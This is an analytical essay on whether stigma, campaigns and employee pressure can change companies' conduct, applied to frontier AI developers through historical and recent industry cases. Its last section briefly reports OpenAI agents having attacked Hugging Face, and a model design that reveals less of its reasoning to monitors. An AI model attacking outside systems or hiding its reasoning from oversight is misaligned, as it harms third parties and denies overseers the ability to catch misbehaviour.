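The campaigns against battery cages are the strongest example of organised pressure succeeding. Open Philanthropy's *Crunch time for cage-free*, a newsletter by Lewis Bollard, head of the funder's farm animal programme, counts more than 2,700 companies worldwide that have pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of the campaigners, reported in August 2025 that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*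 puts the number of companies with pledges due by then at 1,147.

The 92% of 1,147 companies comes to about 1,055, or roughly 39% of all those that pledged. Many of the others had later deadlines. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* counts more than 1,000 pledges that fell due in 2025, which the 92% figure excludes. Companies that chose early deadlines were probably the keenest, so the later group may do worse. The Humane League (2026) was publicly naming companies that had missed their deadlines, and complained that most had given themselves a full decade.

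The count also relies on companies' own announcements and gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a supermarket giant. The share of hens kept cage-free is a better measure of the result. According to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), 48% of American laying hens were cage-free in May 2026, up from 10% a decade earlier.

Company pledges were not the only cause of the shift to cage-free eggs. At least ten American states have passed laws on cage-free eggs, and farmers who supply those states have to comply regardless of any public pressure on supermarkets. Campaigners may have made the laws easier to pass by first persuading big buyers to switch, but nobody can say how many hens would still be in cages without the pledges.

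The same movement has asked for harder changes through the Better Chicken Commitment, which dates from 2016. It requires companies to give chickens more space and better housing, use slower-growing breeds, slaughter the birds more humanely and let outsiders check compliance. According to Food & Drink Technology's *BBFAW*, an annual benchmark of food companies' animal welfare policies found that 39 companies had signed the commitment, but only four said that a substantial part of their supply chain met the core requirements.

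The comparison with eggs isn't entirely fair, because many of the chicken pledges were not due until 2026. Still, many of the same campaigners pressed the same kinds of company on both issues, and companies were much slower to deliver on the chicken demand, which was more expensive and complicated. Signing required little of them, so counting signatures would have made the chicken campaign look far more successful than it was.

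Tesco's record shows how much local costs matter even to a company that is trying to keep a pledge. The Grocer (2026) reports that the supermarket met its 2016 pledge on own-brand eggs in Britain and Ireland but fell short in central Europe. Tesco blamed bird flu and market conditions in Hungary and Slovakia.

### Why divestment barely hurt oil companies

Campaigners for fossil fuel divestment ask universities, pension funds and churches to sell their shares in coal, oil and gas companies. They have won pledges from more than 1,600 institutions with about $40 trillion in total assets, of which fossil fuel shares are only a small part.

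When a university sells its oil shares, somebody else buys them. The price falls only if the buyer demands a discount, and investors who don't share the university's objections see a profitable oil company as a good investment. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury made this argument in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013). They expected divestment to have little direct effect on share prices, but thought the stigma could eventually do more damage by encouraging governments to pass restrictive laws. Berk and van Binsbergen later estimated, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, that divestment changes a company's cost of capital too little to affect its investment decisions.

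Coal companies have been more vulnerable, particularly when the pressure reached their banks. Green and Vallee found that coal companies whose lenders had adopted policies against coal borrowed less and were more likely to close plants than those whose lenders had not. A coal company that loses its bank has to find a new one, and few may be willing, whereas an oil company doesn't need to do anything when one shareholder sells to another. Coal was also already losing customers to cheap gas and renewable power, which gave banks a commercial reason to stop lending.

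The political results are harder to measure. Schifeling and Hoffman studied newspaper coverage of the American climate debate and argued that the divestment campaign drew attention to milder policies, such as a carbon tax, by making them look moderate. But Congress did not pass a carbon tax, and Texas passed a law in 2021 against state investment in financial companies that boycott oil and gas.

Divestment campaigners are asking an oil company to give up the product that earns its money. Its managers are unlikely to do that to avoid embarrassment, however severe, and if one company stopped drilling, state-owned producers in other countries could sell more. A campaign to end frontier AI development faces both problems, but it has one advantage. AI developers need enormous amounts of new capital to keep competing, while a large oil company can pay for much of its drilling out of profits. Investors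 who refused to fund an AI developer could therefore hurt it more than shareholders hurt an oil company by selling its stock, provided that other investors didn't take their place.

### The conditions that recur

The cases suggest five conditions that help public exposure to change a company's conduct.

| Condition | Workplace safety | Indonesian factories | Cage-free eggs | Fossil fuel divestment | Frontier AI |
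|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, checkable demand | Yes | Yes, on pay | Yes | For investors, but not for oil companies | For publishing documents, but rarely for building safely |
| Bounded cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | For reports and audits, but not for long delays |
| Visible brand | Often only local | Yes | Usually | Yes, for the largest | Yes |
| Rivals under the same pressure | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | In America, but hardly in China |
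| Regulator behind the publicity | Yes | Partly | In some states | Rarely | In a few states, with small fines |

There are too few cases to show which of these conditions are necessary for a campaign to succeed. OSHA's press releases worked on companies that few people outside the area had heard of, so a famous brand isn't always necessary. Oil companies have famous brands and still didn't yield. A bounded cost looks more important, since all the clear successes had one and the weakest case didn't.

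Johnson's findings suggest that someone must also be able to use the bad news to press the company to change. Local unions did that for workplace safety, and large buyers such as Nike could do it to their suppliers. AI developers have few unions, but their researchers are hard to replace, and corporate customers could make safety reports a condition of their contracts.

A request that a developer publish its test results before each release meets most of the conditions. It is easy to check, places a limited burden on the developer and applies equally well to every American rival. A demand to stop building frontier models meets hardly any of the conditions, except that the developer has a visible brand. Campaigners might get further by breaking a large demand into parts that resemble the egg pledges. They could, for example, ask every developer to give outside testers two weeks with a finished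 model before releasing it. That would be a real delay for a developer in a race, but the developer would know its length in advance, and anyone could check the dates.

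## What honour and professional standing have changed before

Companies that gave in to bad publicity mostly made concessions that did their business little harm. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in *The Honor Code* (2010) that honour can do more, and even end practices for which people will risk their lives. Scientists have also tried several times to use their profession's standards against dangerous work.

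### Duels and bound feet

Appiah noticed that people knew the arguments against duelling and foot-binding long before they gave up either practice. English law treated killing in a duel as murder, and the Church condemned it, yet in 1829 the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea over an insult. A gentleman who refused a challenge lost the respect of other gentlemen, and he feared this more than a trial, where the jury would probably acquit him. Appiah concluded that argument alone seldom ends such a practice, and that people also have to become ashamed of taking part in it.

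In his account, the English duel lost prestige as it spread. Once tradesmen were challenging one another, duelling no longer marked a man as a gentleman, and newspapers mocked it. In 1844 the army changed its rules to declare it honourable to apologise for an insult and to accept an apology. Duelling had almost died out in England by the mid-1850s.

Donna Andrew argued in 1980 that English critics attacked the whole code of honour in the name of Christianity, law and commerce, so duelling may instead have declined because they persuaded people to reject the code. Ute Frevert's history of the German duel is harder to reconcile with Appiah's account, because middle-class Germans took up duelling too, and it stayed respectable there until the First World War. The British army also punished officers who fought duels, so ridicule wasn't the only pressure on them.

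For several centuries, Chinese families practised foot-binding, bending and binding young girls' feet partly to help them marry well. According to Appiah, the scholars who staffed the empire's government came to see it as a national disgrace in the 1890s, after missionaries had campaigned against it and Japan had defeated China in war. The reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor in 1898 that foot-binding made foreigners laugh at China. His argument worked on officials because they already cared about the country's standing. This fits Miceli and Castelfranchi's view that people feel shame only by standards they share.

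Parents who were ashamed of footbinding still had a practical problem, because a girl with natural feet might not find a husband. Reformers founded societies whose members promised to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to let their sons marry girls like them. In a society of 50 families, a daughter's natural feet were no obstacle to marrying into the other 49. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that such pledges explain how the custom could vanish within a generation. In a survey of Ding County, south of Beijing, Sidney Gamble found that nearly all women born before 1890 had bound feet, but hardly any girls born around 1920 did.

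Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates doubt that honour was the main reason foot-binding ended. They interviewed 1,800 elderly women for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) and concluded that binding had kept rural girls sitting at their spinning and weaving, and that it declined when factory-made cloth destroyed the value of that labour. The new republic also banned foot-binding in 1912, and local officials sent inspectors to enforce the ban. Dorothy Ko wrote in *Cinderella's Sisters* (2005) that the campaign against the practice humiliated women whose feet were already bound and who could do little about it. If Bossen and Gates are right, honour helped to end a custom that was losing its economic use, whereas the economic use of frontier AI is growing.

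### The atomic scientists

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, asked their government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. They wanted a demonstration on uninhabited ground first, followed by international control of nuclear weapons. Their paper, the Manhattan Project's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), is known as the Franck Report, after the committee's chairman, James Franck. It predicted that the bomb could stay secret for only a few years and that an arms race would follow unless governments agreed on controls. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

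The scientists had limited access to officials. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a panel of senior scientists connected the laboratories with the policy makers. That panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer, saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly. In July, 70 scientists at Chicago signed a petition by Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. The petition probably did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

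The scientists had prestige, but because the project was secret, they couldn't embarrass the government in front of voters, and the officials they could reach wanted to end the war. The public could first read the report in May 1946, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it, and the Nuclear Secrecy Blog shows that the Manhattan Project had censored even that version.

The scientists' fame after the war didn't stop the next weapon. In October 1949 a committee of official advisers under Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. But the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb two months earlier, and Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950.

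In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asking governments to settle disputes without war. Ten of its eleven signatories won Nobel Prizes. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought Western and Soviet scientists together in private. Neither the manifesto nor the conferences made weapons work dishonourable. American weapons laboratories kept recruiting, and the world's nuclear stockpile grew from roughly 3,000 warheads in 1955 to about 70,000 in 1986.

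Historians disagree about how much Pugwash contributed to arms control. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista credits such contacts between scientists with changing Soviet policy. His best case is missile defence. At a Pugwash meeting in 1964, two American scientists argued that defences would drive the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected that argument in 1967, but five years later his government signed a treaty limiting defences. Soviet scientists who had been at the meetings may have slowly persuaded their leaders, or the leaders may have changed their minds after the United States began building defences of its own. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit for the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests to mass protest, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before.

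Pugwash scientists were most useful when governments had their own reasons to agree and needed technical ideas, such as ways to verify a test ban. Their help was an achievement for people without official power, but it took years and produced limits on weapons that both sides already had.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists did better in 1974, when they paused their own work. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics.

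In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference could assess them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Despite loud objections, they agreed to end the seven-month pause and resume work under strict rules, with stronger containment for more dangerous experiments. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

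Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, attributes Asilomar's success to the fact that the scientists who called for a halt to the research had the most to gain from continuing it. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped to invent the technique. More than a tenth of the people at Asilomar were journalists, who were free to report the disagreements. Berg thinks this openness won the public's trust and helped biologists avoid restrictive laws. He was the chief organiser, so he is not a neutral judge, but few other professions have stopped promising work before anyone was hurt.

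Scientists had reasons besides honour to obey the moratorium. Most depended on government grants and on journals run by their peers, and risked losing both if they broke it. They also expected to resume their work soon, and feared that Congress would write harsher rules if they didn't write their own. The claim that everyone complied can apply only to open science, because the Soviet Union was then building a secret programme that later used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

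The rules came under strain as soon as scientists stood to gain money and credit for being first. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The next year the journalist Nicholas Wade reported that a team at Boyer's university, racing Harvard to copy the insulin gene, had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the government certified it as safe. The team said it had destroyed the results and started again. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared dangers did not appear, and Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

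Berg doubts that the method used at Asilomar would work for later controversies, because many involve economic self-interest or moral disagreements that no safety rule can settle. At Asilomar, people who wanted to do the same experiments only had to agree on how to do them safely.

### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Human reproductive cloning is the best example of a practice that stigma may have stopped. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to refrain as well. Scientific societies supported him. A few outsiders promised to go ahead, and a company linked to a religious sect claimed a birth in 2002, but nobody has produced a verified cloned human. Many countries banned the practice. The United States never passed a federal ban, so professional disgrace probably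 helped deter cloning there, although several states banned it and the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over it.

The taboo on cloning people was also easier to keep because few people wanted to break it. The Scottish team had needed 277 attempts to get one lamb, and most infertile couples could turn to fertility treatment or donors. Biologists who wanted to work on cloned embryos could study stem cells without trying to make a baby.

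Heritable gene editing tested the profession harder, because it could spare children from inherited diseases. Editing an embryo changes the DNA it will pass to its descendants, so a mistake could last for generations. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV.

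Peers had plenty of chances to stop He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies. Cohen (2019), in *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’*, reported that about 60 people outside the study knew or suspected what he was doing. One of them was Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate. Choi and Marchione (2019), in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*, found from Mello's emails that he objected privately but remained an adviser to He Jiankui's company. He Jiankui had also hired a public relations specialist, which suggests that he expected to win admiration. The prestige of being first gave him a reason to proceed despite his profession's disapproval.

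Soon after the births of the gene-edited babies became public, Chinese scientists signed a letter calling the experiment "crazy", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists condemn ‘crazy’ and ‘unethical’ gene-editing experiment*. China's government ordered a halt to the work within days, and He Jiankui, who led it, later spent three years in prison. The state acted so quickly that it is impossible to tell what the scientists' contempt would have achieved alone.

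The scientific establishment condemned He Jiankui, who said he had created gene-edited babies, but left open the possibility of similar work in future. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called his procedure irresponsible, then said it was time to define a responsible "translational pathway" towards trials. WJCT's *Science Summit Denounces Gene-Edited Babies Claim, But Rejects Moratorium* reported that more than 100 scientists, activists and others had wanted the summit to call for government moratoriums instead. The organisers' approach resembled conditional blame. It gave careful researchers a reason to cooperate, but it also gave investors reason to think the ban might be temporary.

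Most governments had stricter rules. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant laws, guidelines or other policies, and that no country explicitly allowed anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

The taboo on embryo editing began to weaken in 2025. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American startups considering it and a Berkeley conference where about 100 people discussed it. The conference venue is also home to a community that worries about the dangers of AI. A dissenter doesn't need the whole profession's approval if he can find investors and friends who admire him for ignoring it. Preventive, one of the startups, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026).

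Three professional bodies called for a 10-year moratorium on edited babies in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), and repeated the call that November in response to the companies' plans. One of the three startups, Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026, but its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed a conflict between the founders, according to Undark, and she launched a new company, Origin Genomics, with a similar aim. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that her team there was testing editing tools on cells from donated embryos. The profession's disapproval had not deterred Tie, but American law was still an obstacle, and she hoped to persuade Congress to lift the law that stops the FDA from even considering trials.

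He Jiankui's disgrace has also faded. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, relaying an interview with the New York Times, reports that he was at a government-backed research centre near Beijing, in a flat paid for by an unnamed sponsor. He said he experimented only on mice and had been ahead of his time. The authorities have kept his passport. A scholar who knows him thought China now saw him as a potential asset, because it wants to lead the world in biotechnology.

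Still, seven years passed between his announcement and the new startups, and nobody is publicly known to have repeated the experiment. Professional disapproval and law together delayed further attempts while editing became more precise.

### Whether stigma has shut down research fields

Geoffrey Miller's case for stigmatising AI relies on his claim that hostility crushed fields such as behaviour genetics, intelligence research and evolutionary psychology. He also made a milder claim, that hostility radically slowed these fields by frightening off students, funders and journals.

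*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) provides the best direct evidence on how individual scientists respond to public criticism. Critics had publicly attacked a group of American health research grants as a waste of taxpayers' money. The National Institutes of Health defended every grant and withdrew no funding. Kempner surveyed 82 of the researchers and interviewed 30. About half said they now removed controversial words from their applications, and a quarter had dropped whole topics. Four moved to more secure jobs, some of them outside academia.

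Criticism affected research even when nobody lost money, which supports Miller. But the most common response was to describe the work differently, and only about 5% of the researchers surveyed changed jobs. Kempner's survey had no comparison group, and researchers who resented the controversy may have been more willing to answer. An AI company under similar pressure might likewise stop using the word "superintelligence" and keep training the same model.

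Surveys suggest that the fear is widespread. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a 2023 review, cites findings that between 9% and 25% of academics, and 43% of doctoral students, would support campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, professors who were more conservative reported more self-censorship on every disputed conclusion in the survey. These answers measure what people are afraid to say. They can't show that a field has slowed, because that would require comparing its output with what it would have produced without the hostility.

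Behaviour genetics has continued despite the stigma attached to it. In 2018 *Nature Genetics* published a study that linked genes to years of schooling in about 1.1 million people, which suggests that the field could still get funding and publish in leading journals. Cheap gene sequencing had made the research far more productive than it was when the stigma took hold. NPR reports that companies now sell embryo screening for traits such as IQ, though many academics avoid the subject.

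Some dangerous technologies have also survived stigma. In *Are there other technologies besides AGI whose development has been slowed*, a forum exchange with Miller, a reader suggested nuclear power and research that makes viruses more dangerous as examples, but added that the world still has nuclear plants and bombs. Accidents, construction costs and regulation also slowed nuclear power. Miller is right that stigma can shrink a field and change what its members dare to say, but his stronger claim that it crushed the fields he names is wrong for at least one of them.

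### How closely frontier AI resembles these cases

Asilomar worked in a profession small enough for 150 people to speak for it. Even fewer people, the heads of a handful of companies, decide whether to train a frontier model, and several of them have warned about the danger themselves, as Berg's group did. In gene editing, by contrast, one biologist with a willing clinic could defy everyone else. Frontier AI would be harder to pursue alone as long as it needs enormous numbers of chips. But the few who can pursue it don't all share a standard, and some are in China.

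AI companies have a stronger profit motive than the people whom shame restrained in earlier cases. In 1974 nobody was yet making money from recombinant DNA, and cloned babies had no large market. Preventive's $30 million was enough to help revive a practice that scientists around the world had condemned, and Anthropic's deals for computing power are worth $500 billion, more than 16,000 times as much. Duellists risked death for honour alone, so they had nothing to gain once their audience stopped respecting them for it. An AI company that loses the respect of scientists can still keep its customers.

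Law soon became involved in most of these cases, though its role varied. Laws against duelling failed while juries admired duellists, but helped once opinion had turned. Asilomar's biologists relied on voluntary restraint for seven months, then handed their rules to a funding agency. The state jailed the scientist responsible for the gene-edited babies, and a statute still keeps American startups from using edited embryos to start pregnancies. The Franck Report had neither law nor public opinion behind it. AI campaigners are in a better position because the public is alarmed and some early statutes exist, but no law imposes a pause that they could defend.

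People also gave up a practice more readily when they had something respectable to do instead. An insulted officer could accept an apology, and a biologist could run the same experiment in a safer laboratory. Geneticists can treat patients by editing cells that don't pass changes on, and American regulators approved the first such therapy based on the gene-editing tool Crispr in 2023. An AI researcher can move to safety work or to narrow systems for medicine and keep the respect of colleagues. But the researcher's company has no substitute that earns as much as a frontier model, so stopping for good would leave it with little except decline. A pause with a fixed end and agreed conditions for resuming would be closer to what Berg's group asked for. Under the foot-binding reformers' approach, the companies would jointly promise to pause, so that none had to give up its place alone.

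## Whether employees can carry the pressure inside

A pause like the one biologists observed in 1974 would be easier to win from AI companies if their own researchers wanted it. Wiblin thinks the companies already fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys. If so, outside critics can influence a company by persuading its employees, even if they have no power over the company itself.

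### Scarce skills and valuable shares

In 2020, Haydn Belfield surveyed six years of activism by AI researchers and credited its successes to a shared culture and to high demand for a small supply of talent. A developer that loses a few of its best researchers may fall months behind, and those researchers may join a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic also recruit by telling candidates that the work will benefit humanity. People who joined for that reason already share the critics' standard, so on Miceli and Castelfranchi's account they can feel ashamed when the company falls short of it.

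But staff also own part of the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher holds $5 million in shares and would lose half of them if she left now. If objecting alone carries a 10% risk of dismissal, it costs her an expected 0.10 × $2.5 million = $250,000. If 500 colleagues object with her and the company can spare only five people, her risk falls to about 1% and the expected cost to $25,000. This is a good reason to sign open letters with many colleagues. But if she wins a delay that takes 2% off the company's value, she loses $100,000 however many of them signed. Staff therefore have a financial reason to prefer demands that don't hurt the business.

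Loyalty also keeps people quiet. An employee may like her colleagues, or believe that her company is more careful than the competitor that would overtake it.

### Whether a good name attracts researchers

The best experimental evidence comes from data-entry work. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a data-entry firm and advertised jobs to more than 1,100 people. When the advertisement described the work as socially useful, applications rose by 25%, about as much as they would have with a 36% pay rise. Nobody has run the same test on frontier researchers, who earn far more than data-entry workers.

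Figures on AI companies are consistent with this but harder to interpret. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Researchers may prefer the company with the more careful image, but Anthropic was also growing quickly, and new recruits could expect its shares to rise a lot.

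Money can counteract social pressure on employees. In the summer of 2025, Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta soon hired at least eight OpenAI researchers, though its reputation for caution was no better than OpenAI's.

Some employees leave over safety concerns. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, although the company had reportedly fired two of them. Jan Leike, who co-led the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of the computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI closed the team that week and spread its work across other groups.

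An earlier group that left in 2021 did more damage to OpenAI, because Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark then founded Anthropic. The new company gave cautious researchers somewhere else to work and added a strong competitor to the race to develop AI.

To measure the effect of reputation properly, a researcher would have to compare job applications and resignations at a company before and after a scandal with those at a similar company that had no scandal. AI developers don't publish those numbers.

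### Bad press as an argument in meetings

Employees can use a scandal to press their employer without threatening to resign. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had persuaded employers to spend more on responsible AI, the paper's term for work on fairness, bias and AI ethics. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures, and one said "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies".

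A scandal at one AI company can give a worried employee at another something to show her manager. Johnson found a similar effect in workplace safety, where a press release about one employer changed conduct at nearby employers. One participant added that executives fear for their personal brand as well as for the company.

Bad press also made some companies keep quiet about their good work. One participant's employer didn't publicise its responsible AI work for fear that journalists would judge it inadequate. Praise seldom motivated anyone, though one organisation wanted to live up to an ethics award. The employers of seven participants saw a chance to stand out when other companies mistreated or cut their responsible AI teams.

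Few of these employees could have stopped a product. Ten of the 16 said that responsible AI ultimately came second to a useful product and financial success. "We're not in the business of saying 'stop'," said one, who compared their team to a steering wheel. Wang and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks and asked mainly about successes, so we can't tell from the interviews how often the tactic fails. Most participants worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and entertainment. None of the 16 mentioned collective action, which Google's employees had used very effectively five years earlier.

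### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling their chief executive that Google should not be in the business of war. About 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. A week later Google published principles that ruled out weapons work, a pledge it dropped in 2025.

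The decision closely followed the protest, and there is some evidence from inside the company about the reason. According to Gizmodo, Greene told staff that the backlash had been terrible for Google. She didn't distinguish employees' complaints from those of outsiders, and more than 1,000 academics had also signed a letter against the project. But outsiders knew about Google's role largely because employees had been angry enough to discuss it with a reporter. Executives had feared such publicity from the start. In a leaked email from 2017, a senior scientist urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when announcing the deal.

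Two employee protests against contracts larger than Maven failed. In 2019 Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a $479 million contract to supply headsets to the US Army, and Microsoft kept it. In 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, which it shared with Amazon. Maven was worth about $9 million at first, although internal emails predicted it could grow to $250 million a year. The Maven protest also had far more support than the other two, so it isn't clear whether Google yielded because the contract was small or because the protest was large.

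Google's employees changed what their employer did, but the Pentagon went on with Maven and used other suppliers, including Palantir.

### The staff who brought Altman back

OpenAI's staff used even greater power in November 2023, against the board that was supposed to restrain the company. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, as 80,000 Hours recounts. About 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him. Within five days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

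The timing leaves little doubt that the letter mattered, as does the fact that Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it. But employees also had outside support. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, so employees could threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Investors wanted him back too. A planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was also in danger.

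Employees could sign without opposing caution. The board had given staff almost no explanation, and many trusted Altman more. Still, Transformer noted that Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and two other safety-minded employees appeared not to have signed, though Leike called on the board to resign. All four had left by May 2024.

OpenAI had roughly 770 employees at the time of the letter. The eight safety-minded people on *Transformer*'s list were about 1% of that number, and they left over several months instead of threatening to go together. Their departures embarrassed the company but did not stop it from training its next model. To work through staff, a campaign has to reach many people who care more about the product, their shares or the chief executive than about catastrophic risk.

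### How former staff exposed the exit agreements

In the month Leike resigned, Vox exposed the contracts that tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company removed the clause within days. Former employees made the story possible. Kokotajlo had given up his equity to be free to criticise OpenAI, and his refusal to sign helped reveal the clause. After Altman said he had not known about the clause, Vox published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI sweeping power over former employees' shares.

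Exposure seems to have prompted change at OpenAI, which the journalists named, and at Anthropic, which advertised its ethics, but the change didn't reach the whole industry. Anthropic had never tied equity to promises not to criticise the company, but it had put such promises in some severance agreements. One of its founders said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI backed down. Google DeepMind still had lifelong bans on criticism more than two years later.

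In June 2024 a group of mostly former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies to give up non-disparagement clauses and provide an anonymous way to raise concerns. Six of the signatories withheld their names, according to The Verge. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter as part of a pattern already seen at Meta, Google and Twitter, in which a company hires idealists to build safeguards, then loses enthusiasm and cuts their budget. Some of them speak out, and the company then eliminates the team in a reorganisation.

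Dropping the clause cost OpenAI little money, but it probably made later pressure stronger, because people who leave can now criticise the company without giving up shares they have already earned.

### The Pentagon contract, day by day

On the afternoon of Friday 27 February 2026, Altman told staff that an agreement with the Pentagon might be coming (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). He announced it that night. Earlier, he had surprised many people by saying he shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though he was already negotiating his own deal.

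OpenAI published some of the terms on Saturday. Outside observers immediately questioned whether the terms would enforce those limits, and Altman answered questions on X that evening. On Monday morning Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, posted that he didn't think the deal was "worth it". Altman announced the amendments later that day. On Tuesday he told a staff meeting that rushing the deal had been a mistake, according to *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* (Gold, 2026).

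Those dates rule out some explanations. KTVU's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal* reported that the boycott's organisers planned to demonstrate outside OpenAI's offices on Tuesday afternoon, too late to have caused the amendments. The open letter from OpenAI and Google staff came too early to judge their terms. Fortune (2026) dates it to the week before, when its signatories were backing Anthropic's refusal. That leaves the weekend's complaints from staff, customers and outside experts as possible explanations.

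*Fortune* interpreted some of Altman's posts as aimed at his own employees, and the two staff meetings suggest that he took their mood seriously. But customers were deleting the app on the same days. No comparable company signed such a deal and faced public anger while its staff were content, so it is impossible to say how much the employees contributed.

The amendments also matched what many employees wanted. One employee told CNN that colleagues recognised the need to support the government but felt the company had rushed an important contract. It is easier to satisfy people who object to haste and poor communication than those who object to military work. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, asked for independent lawyers to examine the new wording. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, advised employees to assume that the company had given in to the Pentagon and presented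 it as standing firm, according to LiFO's *OpenAI τροποποιεί τη συμφωνία με το Πεντάγωνο μετά τις αντιδράσεις*. He added that many people there had worked in good faith for a fair result.

Altman conceded nothing on how the armed forces would use the technology. He told staff that OpenAI did not "get to make operational decisions" (Good Morning America, *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says*, 2026). At least two senior employees left, one of them for Anthropic, according to Hvylya. By November OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army Secretary two months earlier. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, described the appointment as part of a trend towards defence projects. The staff's anger may have improved the contract, but it didn't stop OpenAI from pursuing military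 work.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Wang lost her job around the beginning of October 2026, along with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it to catch misbehaviour. The three had been trying to preserve this ability. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to adopt designs that would hide the reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit investigating how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

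On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Investigators asked three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

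OpenAI says that the employees it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR that they had broken the policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators.

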